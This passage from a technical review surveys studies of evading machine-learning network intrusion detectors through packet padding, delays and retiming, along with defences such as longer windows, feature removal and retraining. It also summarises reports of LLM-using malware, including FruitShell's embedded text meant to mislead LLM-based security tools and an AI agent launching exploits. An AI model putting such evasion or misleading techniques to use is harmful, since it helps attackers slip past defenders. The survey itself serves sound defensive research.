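The UDP results show that feature-space tests don't always exaggerate evasion. Real padding hid Virut and NSIS from the forest much better than edited feature values did. Falco points out that the malicious UDP packets were small, which left plenty of room for padding. This explains why real padding could work as well as editing the totals, but not why it worked better. It may have helped that real padding also changed the packet-size statistics, which the edits did not.

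The result also depended on the model. The decision tree and the gradient-boosting model both caught about 95% of the padded Virut traffic that the forest mostly missed. The UDP results are less certain, though. The figures for altered values come from a single run, while those for padded packets are averages of ten. The thesis's discussion also describes NSIS as only moderately affected, which contradicts its own table.

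### Delays that disappear when the features are recomputed

Some changes have almost no effect on detection once they are made in packets. In a second test, Falco delayed the infected machine's closing packet by up to one second. Detection of TCP traffic hardly changed for seven of the eight kinds of malware, but the forest's detection rate for the eighth, Artemis, fell from 97% to 73%.

For Murlo, the delay barely changed the detector's input. A one-second delay lengthened its average recorded TCP flow, which lasted about 8 seconds, by less than a hundredth of a second. The software measures duration from the first packet to the last, and the delayed packet was often not the last, for example because the other machine had replied to it. Falco therefore calls this robustness only apparent.

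Adding the delay directly to the duration feature had a very different effect on Murlo. One millisecond cut the forest's detection rate from nearly 100% to 29%. The model had evidently learned to rely on very exact durations, a fragile detail that coarser features are supposed to remove. If durations had been rounded to the nearest second, a one-millisecond change would rarely have mattered. Falco did not test rounding, so its effect on accuracy for unaltered traffic is unknown.

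The use of recordings may also partly explain the stable detection rates. On a live network, the other machine would reply later to a late closing packet, and the connection would last longer. In the edited recording, the reply keeps its original time and can even come before the packet it answers. Novo and Morla shifted the last four packets of each connection together, which probably explains why their delays did lengthen the flows. An attacker on a real network might therefore benefit more from a delay than Falco's results suggest, at least against a detector that relies on duration.

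### Padding and delay in industrial traffic

Delays worked much better in a test on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power substations. Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues studied Modbus TCP, a common protocol for such equipment, in *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*. Controllers use it to poll devices at regular intervals, so normal traffic is very repetitive. The recordings came from CIC Modbus 2023, a public dataset from a simulated substation.

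The attacker controlled a machine outside the industrial network, an operator's control station inside it, or a field device such as a sensor controller. For each position, the researchers trained the same three kinds of model that Falco used, on 800,000 benign and 40,000 malicious flow records. They used a corrected version of CICFlowMeter, and they removed addresses and ports so that the models could not memorise which machine was the attacker.

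They altered the malicious packets in five ways. They could not delay a packet past the next one or pad a message beyond the protocol's maximum length. The attacker could not observe the detector. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates among the three models.

| Change | Outside machine | Control station | Field device |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78–84% | 91–95% |
| Random delays | 100% | 21–29% | 16–26% |
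| Longest allowed delays | 100% | 18–27% | 0–2% |
| Padding half the packets | 37–52% | 36–70% | 36–41% |
| Padding all the packets | 0–34% | 42–79% | 0–11% |
| Longest delays and padding | 0–25% | 20–82% | 27–62% |

Detection fell below 50% in 31 of the 45 combinations of change, position and model, including 14 of the 15 that involved the field device.

Delays had almost no effect on detection when the attacker was outside the network. Galli and colleagues suggest this is because traffic crossing between networks already varies in timing. The models may also have identified this attacker mostly by packet sizes, since padding alone lowered detection sharply.

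Adding more alterations sometimes made evasion less successful. When the attacker controlled the operator's station, the longest delays reduced the random forest's detection rate to 22%. Adding padding to those delays raised it back to 82%, almost the same as on unaltered traffic. Galli and colleagues say that the combined changes may have resembled the normal variation of legitimate traffic, but that should have made detection harder. A simpler possibility is that the larger packet sizes moved the records back across one of the forest's thresholds, into a range that it classified as attacks. An attacker who can't observe the detector couldn't know that the padding had made detection more likely.

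The researchers kept the order of the packets and corrected the length fields, but they worked only on recordings and did not send the altered messages to real equipment. It is therefore uncertain whether every padded command would still have had its intended effect. The control station's detectors missed 16% to 22% of the malicious traffic before the attacker changed anything, and the detection rates in the table include those misses.

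### New timing against Kitsune

The fourth test, from Bushur's (2026) master's thesis at Purdue University Fort Wayne, *Evaluating Traffic Reshaping Attacks Against Machine-Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used packet-based features. Bushur changed only the timing of malicious packets and ran Kitsune on the altered traffic. One version of the attack spaced the packets evenly, and the other used a neural network that had learned the timing of benign traffic.

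Bushur took one malicious flow from each of four recorded attacks: a flood, the Mirai botnet, fuzzing (sending a device malformed input to find faults) and a wiretap on the local network. Kitsune's threshold for each attack came from earlier benign traffic and stayed fixed. The false positive rate never exceeded 0.8%. The table shows the percentage of malicious packets that Kitsune caught.

| Attack | Unaltered | Even spacing | Learned spacing |
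|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirai | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fuzzing | 100% | 52% | 53% |
| Wiretap | 72% | 51% | 47% |

Spacing packets evenly worked about as well as the learned spacing, so the attacker did not need a sophisticated model. Bushur suggests that the flood and Mirai depended most on timing because both send many packets in a short time. Slowing a flood also weakens it, but these results do not show by how much.

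Kitsune missed the retimed flood completely, even though its features still contained enough information to identify it. Bushur used the same features to train three models that learn from labelled attacks: a random forest, a gradient-boosting model called LightGBM, and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. The training data included only benign and unaltered malicious packets, yet all three models caught every packet of the retimed flood and at least 99.8% of the retimed fuzzing.

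All three models detected every Mirai packet before the alteration and none after it. With the wiretap, the forest and TabNet detected at least 98.6% of the retimed packets, while LightGBM detected none, down from 68% of the unaltered ones. Since all the models used the same features and traffic, these differences came from what each model had learned.

### Training on altered traffic

Bushur also trained the three models on both original and retimed attacks. These models caught all the malicious packets of the flood, Mirai and fuzzing attacks, both original and retimed. For the wiretap, detection ranged from 82% to 100%. Models trained only on the original Mirai attack had missed all of its retimed packets, but those packets must still have been distinguishable from benign ones, so they were not collisions in the sense used by the theory.

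Both kinds of example were necessary. TabNet missed all of the original Mirai traffic when its only malicious training examples were retimed. The perfect scores are weak evidence of performance against other attackers, because the training and test packets came from the same malicious flow and the altered packets in both sets had the same kind of timing.

Novo and Morla tested how well a detector works when the attacker alters traffic in a way the defender did not prepare for. They trained 13 versions of their detector, each on flows altered in a different way, and tested every version against every kind of alteration. Each version missed at most 1.6% of the flows altered in the way it had trained on, but often failed against others, and no version was best against every attack. The version trained on changes to all 86 features missed 98% of flows that were altered only by making them 100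 times as long. The version trained on those long flows missed 96% of the flows with all features altered.

The extra training reduced performance on unaltered traffic only slightly. Accuracy stayed above 91%, compared with 95% originally, and none of the 13 versions missed more than 6% of malicious flows.

Novo and Morla then let attacker and defender take turns for five rounds. In each round, FGSM altered flows to evade the current detector, and the defender trained a new detector on them. When the defender trained on only the original traffic and the latest altered flows, the detectors often became vulnerable again to earlier ones. Keeping the altered flows from every round produced a final detector that missed at most 0.1% of the altered flows from any round. This result is an exception to the general finding that no detector was best.

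The final detector had been trained on all of those flows, so the better evidence is how each detector did against the next attack, which was designed for it. With all earlier examples kept in training, the first retrained detector missed 99.5% of the new flows, the second 14.3%, the third 0.5% and the fourth 3.0%. This is encouraging, but the attack worked on feature values and could change any of them, so some of the resistance may be to traffic that cannot exist. A stronger method than FGSM might also still have succeeded.

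According to Falco, Homoliak and colleagues (2018) applied delays, packet loss, duplication and fragmentation to TCP connections and tested five classifiers, mainly to train classifiers to recognise attacks disguised in these ways.

### What follows for flow summaries

Flow summaries alone do not prevent evasion. In the two Italian studies, attackers who knew nothing about the features or the model's verdicts, and who followed the rules of the protocol, hid much of their traffic from detectors that had previously caught most of it. But evasion rates varied too much with the malware, the protocol and the model for a single rate to describe flow-based detection.

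Falco's TCP results partly fit the prediction that the links between summaries make coarse detectors look stronger when attackers have to alter packets. The UDP results contradict it. Neither result shows an advantage for coarse features, because Falco did not test a packet-based detector, which might have gained just as much from the switch to real packets.

The results also give little evidence that totals protect a detector in proportion to how hard they are to change. Padding tripled the average size of Neris's TCP flows, and the forest still caught 69% of them. It increased the size of Artemis's flows by only 56%, but detection fell to 44%. Detection probably depended on how close the original traffic was to traffic the model classified as benign, which the size of the change does not measure.

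None of these experiments gave the same altered packets to detectors whose features differ in level of detail. Novo and Morla, Falco, Galli and colleagues, and the NetFlow study used only flow records, and Bushur used only Kitsune's packet-based statistics. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller included both kinds of detector in a 2019 study, but according to Falco they altered packets to attack the packet-based detectors and feature values to attack the flow-based ones.

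None of the experiments tested a summary of a host's traffic over a longer period either. That would be worth testing because padding that hides individual flows may barely change such a summary. Falco's padding hid 98% of Neris's UDP flows from the random forest by adding about 2,000 bytes to the average flow. If the example host had padded all 150 of its connections by that much, its hourly total of 9,000,000 bytes would have grown by only about 3%, and its connection count would not have changed.

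## Defences that change what the detector sees or learns

A defender can make evasion harder by giving the detector more packets to examine, removing features that attackers can change, or retraining the model. The term "coarse" covers both longer windows and fewer features, so tests of the first two defences are partly tests of coarse features. Each defence has a drawback, which may be later alerts, lower accuracy on clean traffic, or more computing and labelling.

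### Longer observation windows

The clearest test of a longer window comes from research on internet censorship. *NETGUISE* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studies classifiers that a censor could use to recognise the application behind an encrypted connection from the size, direction and timing of its first 30 packets. The evader tries to make a blocked application look like a particular permitted one by changing packet sizes and timing, but cannot change packet directions.

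The defence experiments used VANT, a dataset of traffic from virtual private networks. Its five classes are file transfer, streaming, chat, internet calls, and command and control, which also includes proxies and other tunnels. The evader disguised calls and command-and-control traffic as streaming or chat, changing only the first 30 packets of each connection.

The table gives percentages, with F1 averaged over the five classes. The last column counts connections that the classifier put in any wrong class. This measure is closer to evasion in intrusion detection, where malware only has to avoid the malicious class.

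| What the classifier uses | F1 on unaltered traffic | Taken for the chosen application | Taken for any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 packets, all features | 97.2 | 82.4 | 90.2 |
| 50 packets, all features | 98.8 | 43.6 | 68.7 |
| 100 packets, all features | 97.7 | 26.1 | 46.4 |
| 30 packets, without sizes | 62.1 | 42.3 | 56.4 |
| 30 packets, directions only | 41.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

Extending the window from 30 packets to 100 cut targeted evasion by more than two thirds and left accuracy on clean traffic about the same. The classifier still misclassified almost half of the disguised connections.

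The starting figure of 82.4% is for an evader who sees the whole 30-packet window before changing anything, which is impossible on a live connection. When the evader had to decide on each change before the next packet arrived, targeted evasion on the same dataset averaged 33%. Wu and colleagues ran the defence experiments only with the stronger evader, so their results do not show how much a longer window would help against the more realistic one.

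The longer window worked because it added packets that the evader had not altered, which made up 70 of the 100 packets in the window. Malware that controls its own traffic could disguise all 100, though the experiment did not test this. The attacker would then need more extra bytes or delay, but the longer window might not lower the evasion rate nearly as much. The experiment also provides little evidence about averaging or totals, because the classifier still received the details of every packet.

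A longer window delays the decision. If the example connection sends a packet every half second, the 30th arrives after 14.5 seconds, the 50th after 24.5 and the 100th after 49.5. The detector has to store information about every open connection for that long, which takes a lot of memory on a fast link. Some connections are also too short to benefit. If malware's connection to its server lasts only 20 packets, a 100-packet window captures no more of it than a 30-packet window does.

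Accuracy can also fall, depending on the model. In a separate test of four classifiers on unaltered traffic, the F1 of Grad-BP, which uses cumulative statistics, fell from 94.5% with 30 packets to 89.4% with 100. The other three changed by less than 3 points. Wu and colleagues attribute losses at 100 packets to noise from bulk transfers later in the connection.

### Removing packet sizes and timing

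Wu and colleagues also removed features that the evader could change, while keeping the 30-packet window. Removing packet sizes reduced targeted evasion to 42.3%, about the same as with a 50-packet window, but it also lowered F1 on unaltered traffic by 35 points. The longer window had slightly raised F1.

The version that used only packet directions was almost impossible to evade because the evader's changes did not alter its input. The 2.7% of connections that still evaded it were presumably ones it would have misclassified anyway. However, it was a poor classifier, with an F1 of 41.5%, because packet directions alone do not contain enough information for this task.

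These classifiers had only three kinds of information, so losing one was serious. Flow records often contain dozens of overlapping statistics, so a defender may be able to discard many of them without losing much information.

### The Perturb-ability Score

In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy developed a score for choosing which flow features to discard. It estimates how easily an attacker could change a feature in real traffic without breaking the connection or defeating the purpose of the attack. Han and colleagues had removed the features that their own attack exploited most, whereas the Perturb-ability Score can be calculated without running an attack.

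Each feature receives five marks between 0 and 1, where a lower mark means that the feature is harder to change:

- Function: 0 for protocols, addresses, ports and fields such as the service or the state of the connection, because changing them could stop the traffic from working. All other features receive 1.
- Range: 1 if the feature has more than 255 possible values. Below that, the mark decreases in a straight line to 0.5 for a feature with two values, which leaves an attacker little choice. A feature that never varies receives 0.
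- Links: 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2^*n*, where *n* is the number of other features strongly correlated with this one. The mark is 1 with no such features, 0.75 with one and 0.625 with two.
- Access: 1 if the attacker's own packets determine the feature, or if it closely follows a feature that they determine. A feature of the replies or of other connections receives 0.5 if it is correlated with several features under the attacker's control, and 0 if it is correlated with none.
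- Spread: 0.5 for features such as averages and standard deviations, which depend on all the packets in the flow. Other features receive 1.

The score is the fifth root of the product of the five marks, so any mark of 0 makes the score 0, as it does for the destination port. Suppose a flow's duration is strongly correlated with two other features, which gives it a correlation mark of 0.625, and it receives 1 for everything else. Its score is the fifth root of 0.625, or 0.91. An average packet size with the same number of correlations also has its spread mark halved to 0.5, so its score is the fifth root of 0.3125, or 0.79.

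Features that score at least 0.87 count as highly changeable. This threshold is the fifth root of 0.5, so a feature can have one mark of 0.5 and still count as highly changeable. Features that score 0 count as hard to change, and the rest are in between. In UNSW-NB15, 18 of the 47 features were highly changeable and 25 scored 0. In a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 31 of the 88 features were highly changeable and 38 scored 0.

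The rejected features include duration, start time and the longest gap between packets from the attacker's side. The destination address and the service are among the features that score 0.

Under the score's rules, the total bytes sent from the attacker's side would always count as highly changeable, however many features are linked to it, while an average with even one linked feature would not. This fits the argument that averages dilute small changes, but not the case of an attacker who pads every packet. The score also doesn't account for whether a feature is easier to raise than to lower.

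#### Detection without the changeable features

After using the score to reject features, a defender can either remove them and train a new model, or mask them by replacing each feature's values with a fixed value, such as its average in the training data. Masking lets the defender keep an existing model.

The table shows the range of F1 scores for four models: a support vector machine, a random forest and two kinds of neural network. The last dataset consists of packet recordings of malware and benign traffic. In the two right-hand columns, the models used only features that score 0.

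| Dataset | All features | Other features removed before training | Other features masked after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.954–0.961 | 0.954–0.959 | 0.941–0.953 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, corrected | 0.999–1.000 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.975–0.990 |
| Malware recordings | 0.985–1.000 | 0.989–1.000 | 0.442–0.980 |

Removing the features before training had almost no effect on accuracy. Masking them in a model already trained on them was riskier, and on the malware recordings it cut the support vector machine's recall from 99.7% to 30.6%. Adjusting the machine's threshold and some other settings brought its F1 for malicious traffic back up to 0.82.

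The middle column shows no loss, which is surprising given the large losses that Wu and colleagues found. Flow records contain more redundancy, and separating malicious from benign traffic may be easier than telling five applications apart. But the datasets may also have made the task too easy. In the first two datasets, the remaining features included the region of the destination address and the application associated with its port. If the attacks in a dataset target only a few machines, a detector can use such features to recognise the recording rather than the attack.

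The two researchers acknowledge that addresses carry this risk, and they excluded them from the test on malware recordings, where accuracy also remained high. However, each experiment trained and tested on records from the same dataset. Atif and Ali's models also did almost perfectly under those conditions, but one then failed on a second network. It is therefore unknown whether the features that score 0 are still enough on an unfamiliar network.

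#### Evasion without the changeable features

In a test on the malware recordings, an attacker who knew nothing about the detector padded the malicious packets. This evaded the support vector machine 22.5% of the time with TCP and 39.4% with UDP, and one of the neural networks 38.4% of the time with UDP. The other two models were unaffected. After the defender removed or masked every feature with a score above 0, the attack never evaded any of the four models.

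A second test altered feature values in UNSW-NB15, with rules meant to keep the records valid. The two attack methods succeeded 19.8% and 59.7% of the time before masking, and never afterwards. (All these success rates count only records that the detector had first classified correctly, but divide by all attempts.)

Retraining on altered records worked nearly as well, lowering the two rates in the second test to 0.8% and 3.9%. Generating those records took at least 40 minutes for each method, whereas masking did not require this step. The test was also easy for the retrained models, because it used the same methods that had produced their training examples.

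The zeros for feature removal are less impressive than they look because padding a packet changes sizes and totals, and the defender had removed these features. The model therefore received the same input whether or not the attacker padded anything. The result supports the score's classification of the features that these attacks changed, but does not show what would happen if an attacker changed the remaining features.

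Some malware could probably change features that the score treats as fixed. Whoever runs a command-and-control server can choose its port and location and control its replies. The score treats ports and addresses as fixed, and may treat features of the replies as beyond the attacker's control. These assumptions are more reasonable for an attack on somebody else's server. Counts that cover several connections can also score 0, although malware can influence them by opening more or fewer connections.

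Sheatsley and colleagues' attack often succeeded with control of only five features. The two researchers reply that they aim to leave attackers with as few changeable features as possible, probably fewer than five, and not just to shrink the list. That seems right, but the number of features an attacker can still change depends on the attack. A single list of safe features for floods, scans and command-and-control traffic will include some that attackers can change in at least one of these cases.

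### Retraining on recent traffic

Normal traffic changes over time, so defenders have a reason to retrain their models even if nobody is trying to evade them. Retraining may also make an attacker's knowledge of the model outdated. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested this in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* with three models that used 50 features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

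The researchers retrained the models daily on a random sample of the traffic from all days so far, so that the models would still detect older attacks. The training data contained no altered records. The attacker had full knowledge of one day's model and used it to alter feature values on that day and the next two. The table shows recall under PGD, the strongest of the three attack methods against most of the models.

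| Model | No attack | Same-day knowledge | Day-old knowledge | Two-day-old knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 100% | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Convolutional neural network | 100% | 92% | 97% | 98% |

The researchers altered benign records as well as malicious ones, so recall alone understates the damage to the convolutional network. The network's precision fell from 0.99 to 0.55 on the first day, then recovered to 0.90 and 0.96 as the attacker's knowledge aged.

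One day of retraining therefore undid most of the attack's effect, although the simple network still missed 10% to 14% of malicious records. This is encouraging because the attacker began with more knowledge than a real one is likely to have. But the different attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 took place on different days, so each day's retraining may have changed the models more than it would on a network with steadier traffic.

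The result also applies only to attacks that depend on the details of one model. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on simple changes made without knowledge of the detector. Falco's padding and the changes that Galli and colleagues made to industrial traffic were of this kind and hid a lot of malicious traffic. An attacker who trains a substitute model could also retrain it, if they could still get recent traffic from the target network.

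### Retraining against an attacker who adapts

A defender can respond to an attack by adding altered traffic to the training data, but the attacker can then respond to the new model. In *Adapting Under Fire*, Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) had an attacking program and a defending program take turns. The detector was an XGBoost model that used the bytes in each packet's headers and payload to judge that packet on its own, which is about as fine-grained as traffic features can be.

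The attacking program learned by trial and error which header fields to change, while the defending program learned which of four methods to use to update the detector. The table shows the detector's accuracy before and after one such update, as a range over three versions of the attacker. The figures for ACI-IoT-2023 weight each class equally.

| | CIC-IDS2017 | ACI-IoT-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector, before the attack | 96–98% | 93–98% |
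| Original detector, under attack | 64–69% | 68–70% |
| Updated detector, before the attack | 92–96% | 80–86% |
| Updated detector, under attack | 76–78% | 66–68% |

On CIC-IDS2017, the update raised accuracy under attack by 6 to 14 points and lowered accuracy before the attack by at most 5 points. On ACI-IoT-2023, it lowered accuracy before the attack by 8 to 15 points and did not improve accuracy under attack. These figures include benign packets, so they can't be converted directly into evasion rates.

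Rivas and colleagues also report that two or three updates, each with 25 to 30 labelled packets, can raise accuracy by 30%. That gain appears to measure recovery from one set of changes, before the attacker retrains. The smaller gains in the table are more relevant to adaptive malware.

Updating a detector also requires labelled traffic, and analysts may not identify malicious packets until hours after an attack. To avoid the delay, the detector can label new traffic itself and learn from its most confident predictions. This did worst of the four update methods on a measure that combined gains in accuracy with the amount of data used, while labelling a small random sample by hand did much better. Self-labelling is also risky in principle, because the detector labels malicious traffic that evades it as benign. Each update also took considerably more computing than the attacker's changes.

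Wu and colleagues ran a longer test of their traffic classifier over multiple rounds. In each round, the evader trained a new model against the current classifier. The defender then trained a new classifier on the original traffic plus an equal amount of newly disguised traffic with its true labels.

| Rounds of retraining | Taken for the chosen application | Taken for any wrong class |
|---|---|---|
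| 0 | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 55.5% |

Targeted evasion fell by about 20 percentage points in the first round of retraining but by only 3 in the fourth. Evasion rates for two older attacks fell from about 60% to 16% and 18%, so a defender who tested only against those attacks would have overestimated how well retraining works. Wu and colleagues warn that a classifier trained to catch the remaining disguises may raise more false alarms on the permitted applications they imitate.

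Four rounds of retraining brought targeted evasion down to about the same level as extending the window from 30 packets to 50. The comparison slightly favours the longer window, because the evader adapted to each retrained classifier but did not start changing later packets when the window grew. Retraining might have reduced evasion further if the defender had kept the disguised traffic from every round, as Novo and Morla did for their most successful detectors. Wu and colleagues used only the traffic from the latest round, to isolate that round's effect.

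### Detectors that combine many connections

Padding that hides single connections barely changes a host's hourly total, so a detector that uses such totals might be harder to evade. Graph-based detectors are the closest approach that researchers have tested. They represent hosts as points and the connections between them as lines, usually with a separate graph for each window of a few minutes or hours. A model learns the normal pattern of connections and flags those that do not fit it. This can reveal an intruder who moves from machine to machine, even if each connection looks ordinary.

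Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reimplemented five graph-based detectors and ran them on four datasets. The original studies had tested them only on unaltered traffic. For three of the five, Zhao and Hassan simulated an attacker who adds harmless-looking connections around a malicious one without changing it.

The table shows how many malicious connections each detector flagged at first, and how many added connections were enough to hide them all. The limit was 50 added connections for each malicious one. CI-2017 is a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017.

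| Detector | Campus | CI-2017 | LANL | OpTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | None flagged | 145 flagged, none hidden | 352 flagged, 2 added | 1,053 flagged, 20 added |
| Euler | None flagged | None flagged | 407 flagged, 5 added | 1,059 flagged, 10 added |
| VGRNN | None flagged | 3 flagged, 2 added | 371 flagged, 2 added | 94% hidden with 50 added |

Robustness depended on both the detector and the dataset. The attack hid every malicious connection that Argus had flagged on LANL by adding two connections for each, but it could not hide any that Argus had flagged on CI-2017. In four of the twelve cases, the detector had caught nothing before the attack, so there were no detections to evade.

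These are worst-case figures, because the attacker used the model's internal calculations to choose which connections to add, and Zhao and Hassan added them to the graph without sending real traffic. A real attacker can open extra connections from a machine they already control, but would have to guess which ones would help. If each of the 352 malicious connections on LANL needed its own two additions, the attacker would also have to make about 700 extra connections, which a simple count of connections per host might reveal.

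Graph-based detectors use information from other connections to judge each one, so an attacker can influence the verdict without changing the malicious connection. Wider summaries therefore protect against some changes, such as padding, but make the detector vulnerable to others. Zhao and Hassan did not test flow-based detectors against the same attacker, so their experiment cannot show whether the overall effect helps the defender.

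#### Accuracy, delay and computing

The choice of window had a large effect on clean accuracy, which Zhao and Hassan measured with average precision. This metric summarises precision over all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. On OpTC, Argus scored 0.760 with a 6-minute window and 0.033 with a 150-minute window, but VGRNN and another detector, Pikachu, did best with 150 minutes. Across 16 combinations of detector and dataset, the worst window scored on average 38% below the best. A longer window is therefore not reliably better for these detectors, in contrast to the results for the traffic classifier.

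Adding finer detail was no more reliable. Argus can use statistics about each flow as well as the pattern of contacts. Adding the flow statistics lowered its average precision on OpTC from 0.760 to 0.033 but raised it on LANL from 0.014 to 0.105.

Most of these detectors cannot score a connection until the window closes. When Zhao and Hassan replayed the traffic at its original speed, the median wait before scoring could begin was 40 minutes, and none of the 18 combinations they tested could raise an alert as events arrived. Some also needed a lot of time or memory, with the longest run taking 17 hours and the highest memory use reaching 102 gigabytes.

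Much of this computation may be unnecessary. Zhao and Hassan built GIDS-Lite, a simple detector with no neural network that uses statistics such as how many hosts a machine contacts and how often two hosts have communicated before. It finished in under two minutes and used 11 gigabytes of memory. It had the highest average precision on CI-2017 and OpTC, while Pikachu had the highest on Campus and VGRNN on LANL.

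GIDS-Lite would still be hard to use in practice. At a false positive rate of 1%, its recall was 94% on CI-2017, 62% on LANL, 9% on Campus and 0% on OpTC. Zhao and Hassan could not run their attack against it because it has no graph model whose calculations the attacker could exploit. They do not count this as evidence of robustness. An attacker might instead try to change the contact counts by spreading activity over more machines or a longer period, but they did not test this.

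## What is known from real networks

In the experiments described so far, researchers played the attacker. Evidence about criminals and state hackers comes mainly from security companies, government response teams and AI developers, who sometimes discover attackers using their models. There is plenty of evidence that malware imitates ordinary traffic and, since 2025, that some malware uses AI, but almost none that malware adapts its traffic to a machine-learning detector.

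### Malware that imitates ordinary traffic

Attackers often misuse Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing an organisation's defences, partly because they can customise how its command-and-control traffic looks. The security company Palo Alto Networks lists the hacking group APT40 and the malware families Qbot and Bokbot among Cobalt Strike's users. Signatures detect well-known customisations but easily miss new ones.

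Those signatures mostly match text in web addresses and message headers. Changing that text may hardly affect a connection's size, duration or packet count, so a change that evades a signature doesn't necessarily evade a flow-based detector.

In another case study from Palo Alto Networks, malicious traffic mimicked legitimate software and used valid domains, but still produced anomalies that a defender could detect. Both accounts come from a company that sells detection products and can only describe the imitations it has noticed.

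### Malware that uses AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November 2025 that attackers had begun to use AI-enabled malware in real operations, including tools that change their behaviour while running. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* describes four examples:

- PromptSteal, used by the Russian group APT28, asks a language model to write commands, then runs them to collect and steal data.
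- PromptFlux, which is experimental, asks Google's Gemini model to rewrite its source code every hour.
- PromptLock, also experimental, uses a language model to generate malicious scripts as it runs.
- FruitShell contains fixed text meant to mislead security systems that use language models.

None of these programs is described as adapting its traffic to a detector. PromptFlux's new code might defeat a signature for the old file, but if the program still sends the same packets, its flow record is unchanged. FruitShell targets AI-based defences, but its text is fixed in advance and aimed at language models rather than models that classify traffic by packet size and timing.

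Researchers at New York University built PromptLock as a proof of concept, and the security firm ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. *Hackers Begin Using LLM Models to Develop “Intelligent Malware”* (2025), an official warning from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), summarises Google's findings, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

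Attackers' use of AI has grown since then. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group mainly described productivity gains in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. By May, it was describing "industrial-scale" use of generative models. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) covers the group's November report, which describes a system that exploited already-patched flaws without human input.

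Stinson and Mitchell rated the effort of evading most botnet detectors as high because someone would have to edit the bot's code. An AI agent that can write exploits might also be able to make those edits, which could reduce the effort. This is an inference, and Google did not report it.

### Malware that adapts to a trained detector

There appears to be no publicly documented case, outside of tests, of malware adapting its traffic to a machine-learning network detector. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes the most direct search for anything similar. A gradient shows how a model's score changes as each input changes, and attacks such as FGSM and PGD use it to choose how to alter the inputs. The search covered the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm caused by AI systems, and found no real incident that involved gradients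 or inputs altered to fool a model.

They then examined phishing pages from a security company's deployed deep-learning detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, most of which differed from anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that have been known for decades but still work against modern models. The sample excludes any pages that the detector confidently mistook for harmless, which might include more sophisticated attacks. It also concerns web pages, so it is only indirect evidence about network traffic.

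*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. This does not rule out other kinds of adaptation, because an attacker could also adjust traffic by trial and error, as Rigaki and Garcia's experimental malware did.

Lists of "real-world" attacks on AI can mislead because some of the attacks were carried out by researchers. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of such attacks, includes the evasion of a malware-traffic detector, but PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic* labels it an exercise by Palo Alto Networks researchers. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the same exercise. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that academics carried out some of the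 supposedly real attacks without malice.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, trained a detector on altered traffic from the hacking tool Empire so that it would resist attempts to evade machine learning. This shows that a vendor takes the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that anyone has attempted such an attack.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that attackers never adapt to trained detectors. Successful evasion produces no alert, and an investigator who finds disguised traffic may not be able to tell whether the attacker was trying to fool a trained model, a signature or a human analyst. Attackers may also have had little reason to adapt. *The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection* (Dietz et al.) reports that most intrusion detectors in use still rely on signatures. Attackers may behave differently if trained detectors become common.

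### What practitioners need from evaluations

Security teams have not prioritised defences against these attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute this to the simple tactics that real attackers use, and recommend judging attacks and defences by the resources they require, including human effort. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Only three of those 88 gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

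Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of attempts. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608. But the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the attack with fewer attempts may have taken more work.

Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that a defence can be worthwhile even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. By this standard, a coarse detector that resists simple padding could be useful even if an expert with a copy of the model could evade it.

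Practitioners have doubts about accuracy on ordinary traffic too. Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023), in *Pragmatic Assessment of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, attribute these doubts to research that tries to beat earlier methods and overlooks what deployment requires. A slightly more accurate detector may be useless to an organisation whose hardware can't run it fast enough. They tested hundreds of configurations under various attacks and on four hardware platforms, and checked their claims in a study with practitioners.

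### Why laboratory accuracy may not carry over

#### Old and flawed datasets

An attack often produces thousands of nearly identical flows. If a researcher randomly splits flows between the training and test sets, a model can score well by recognising flows from an attack it has already seen. Campos (2026) measured this effect in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* by keeping each attack entirely in one set or the other.

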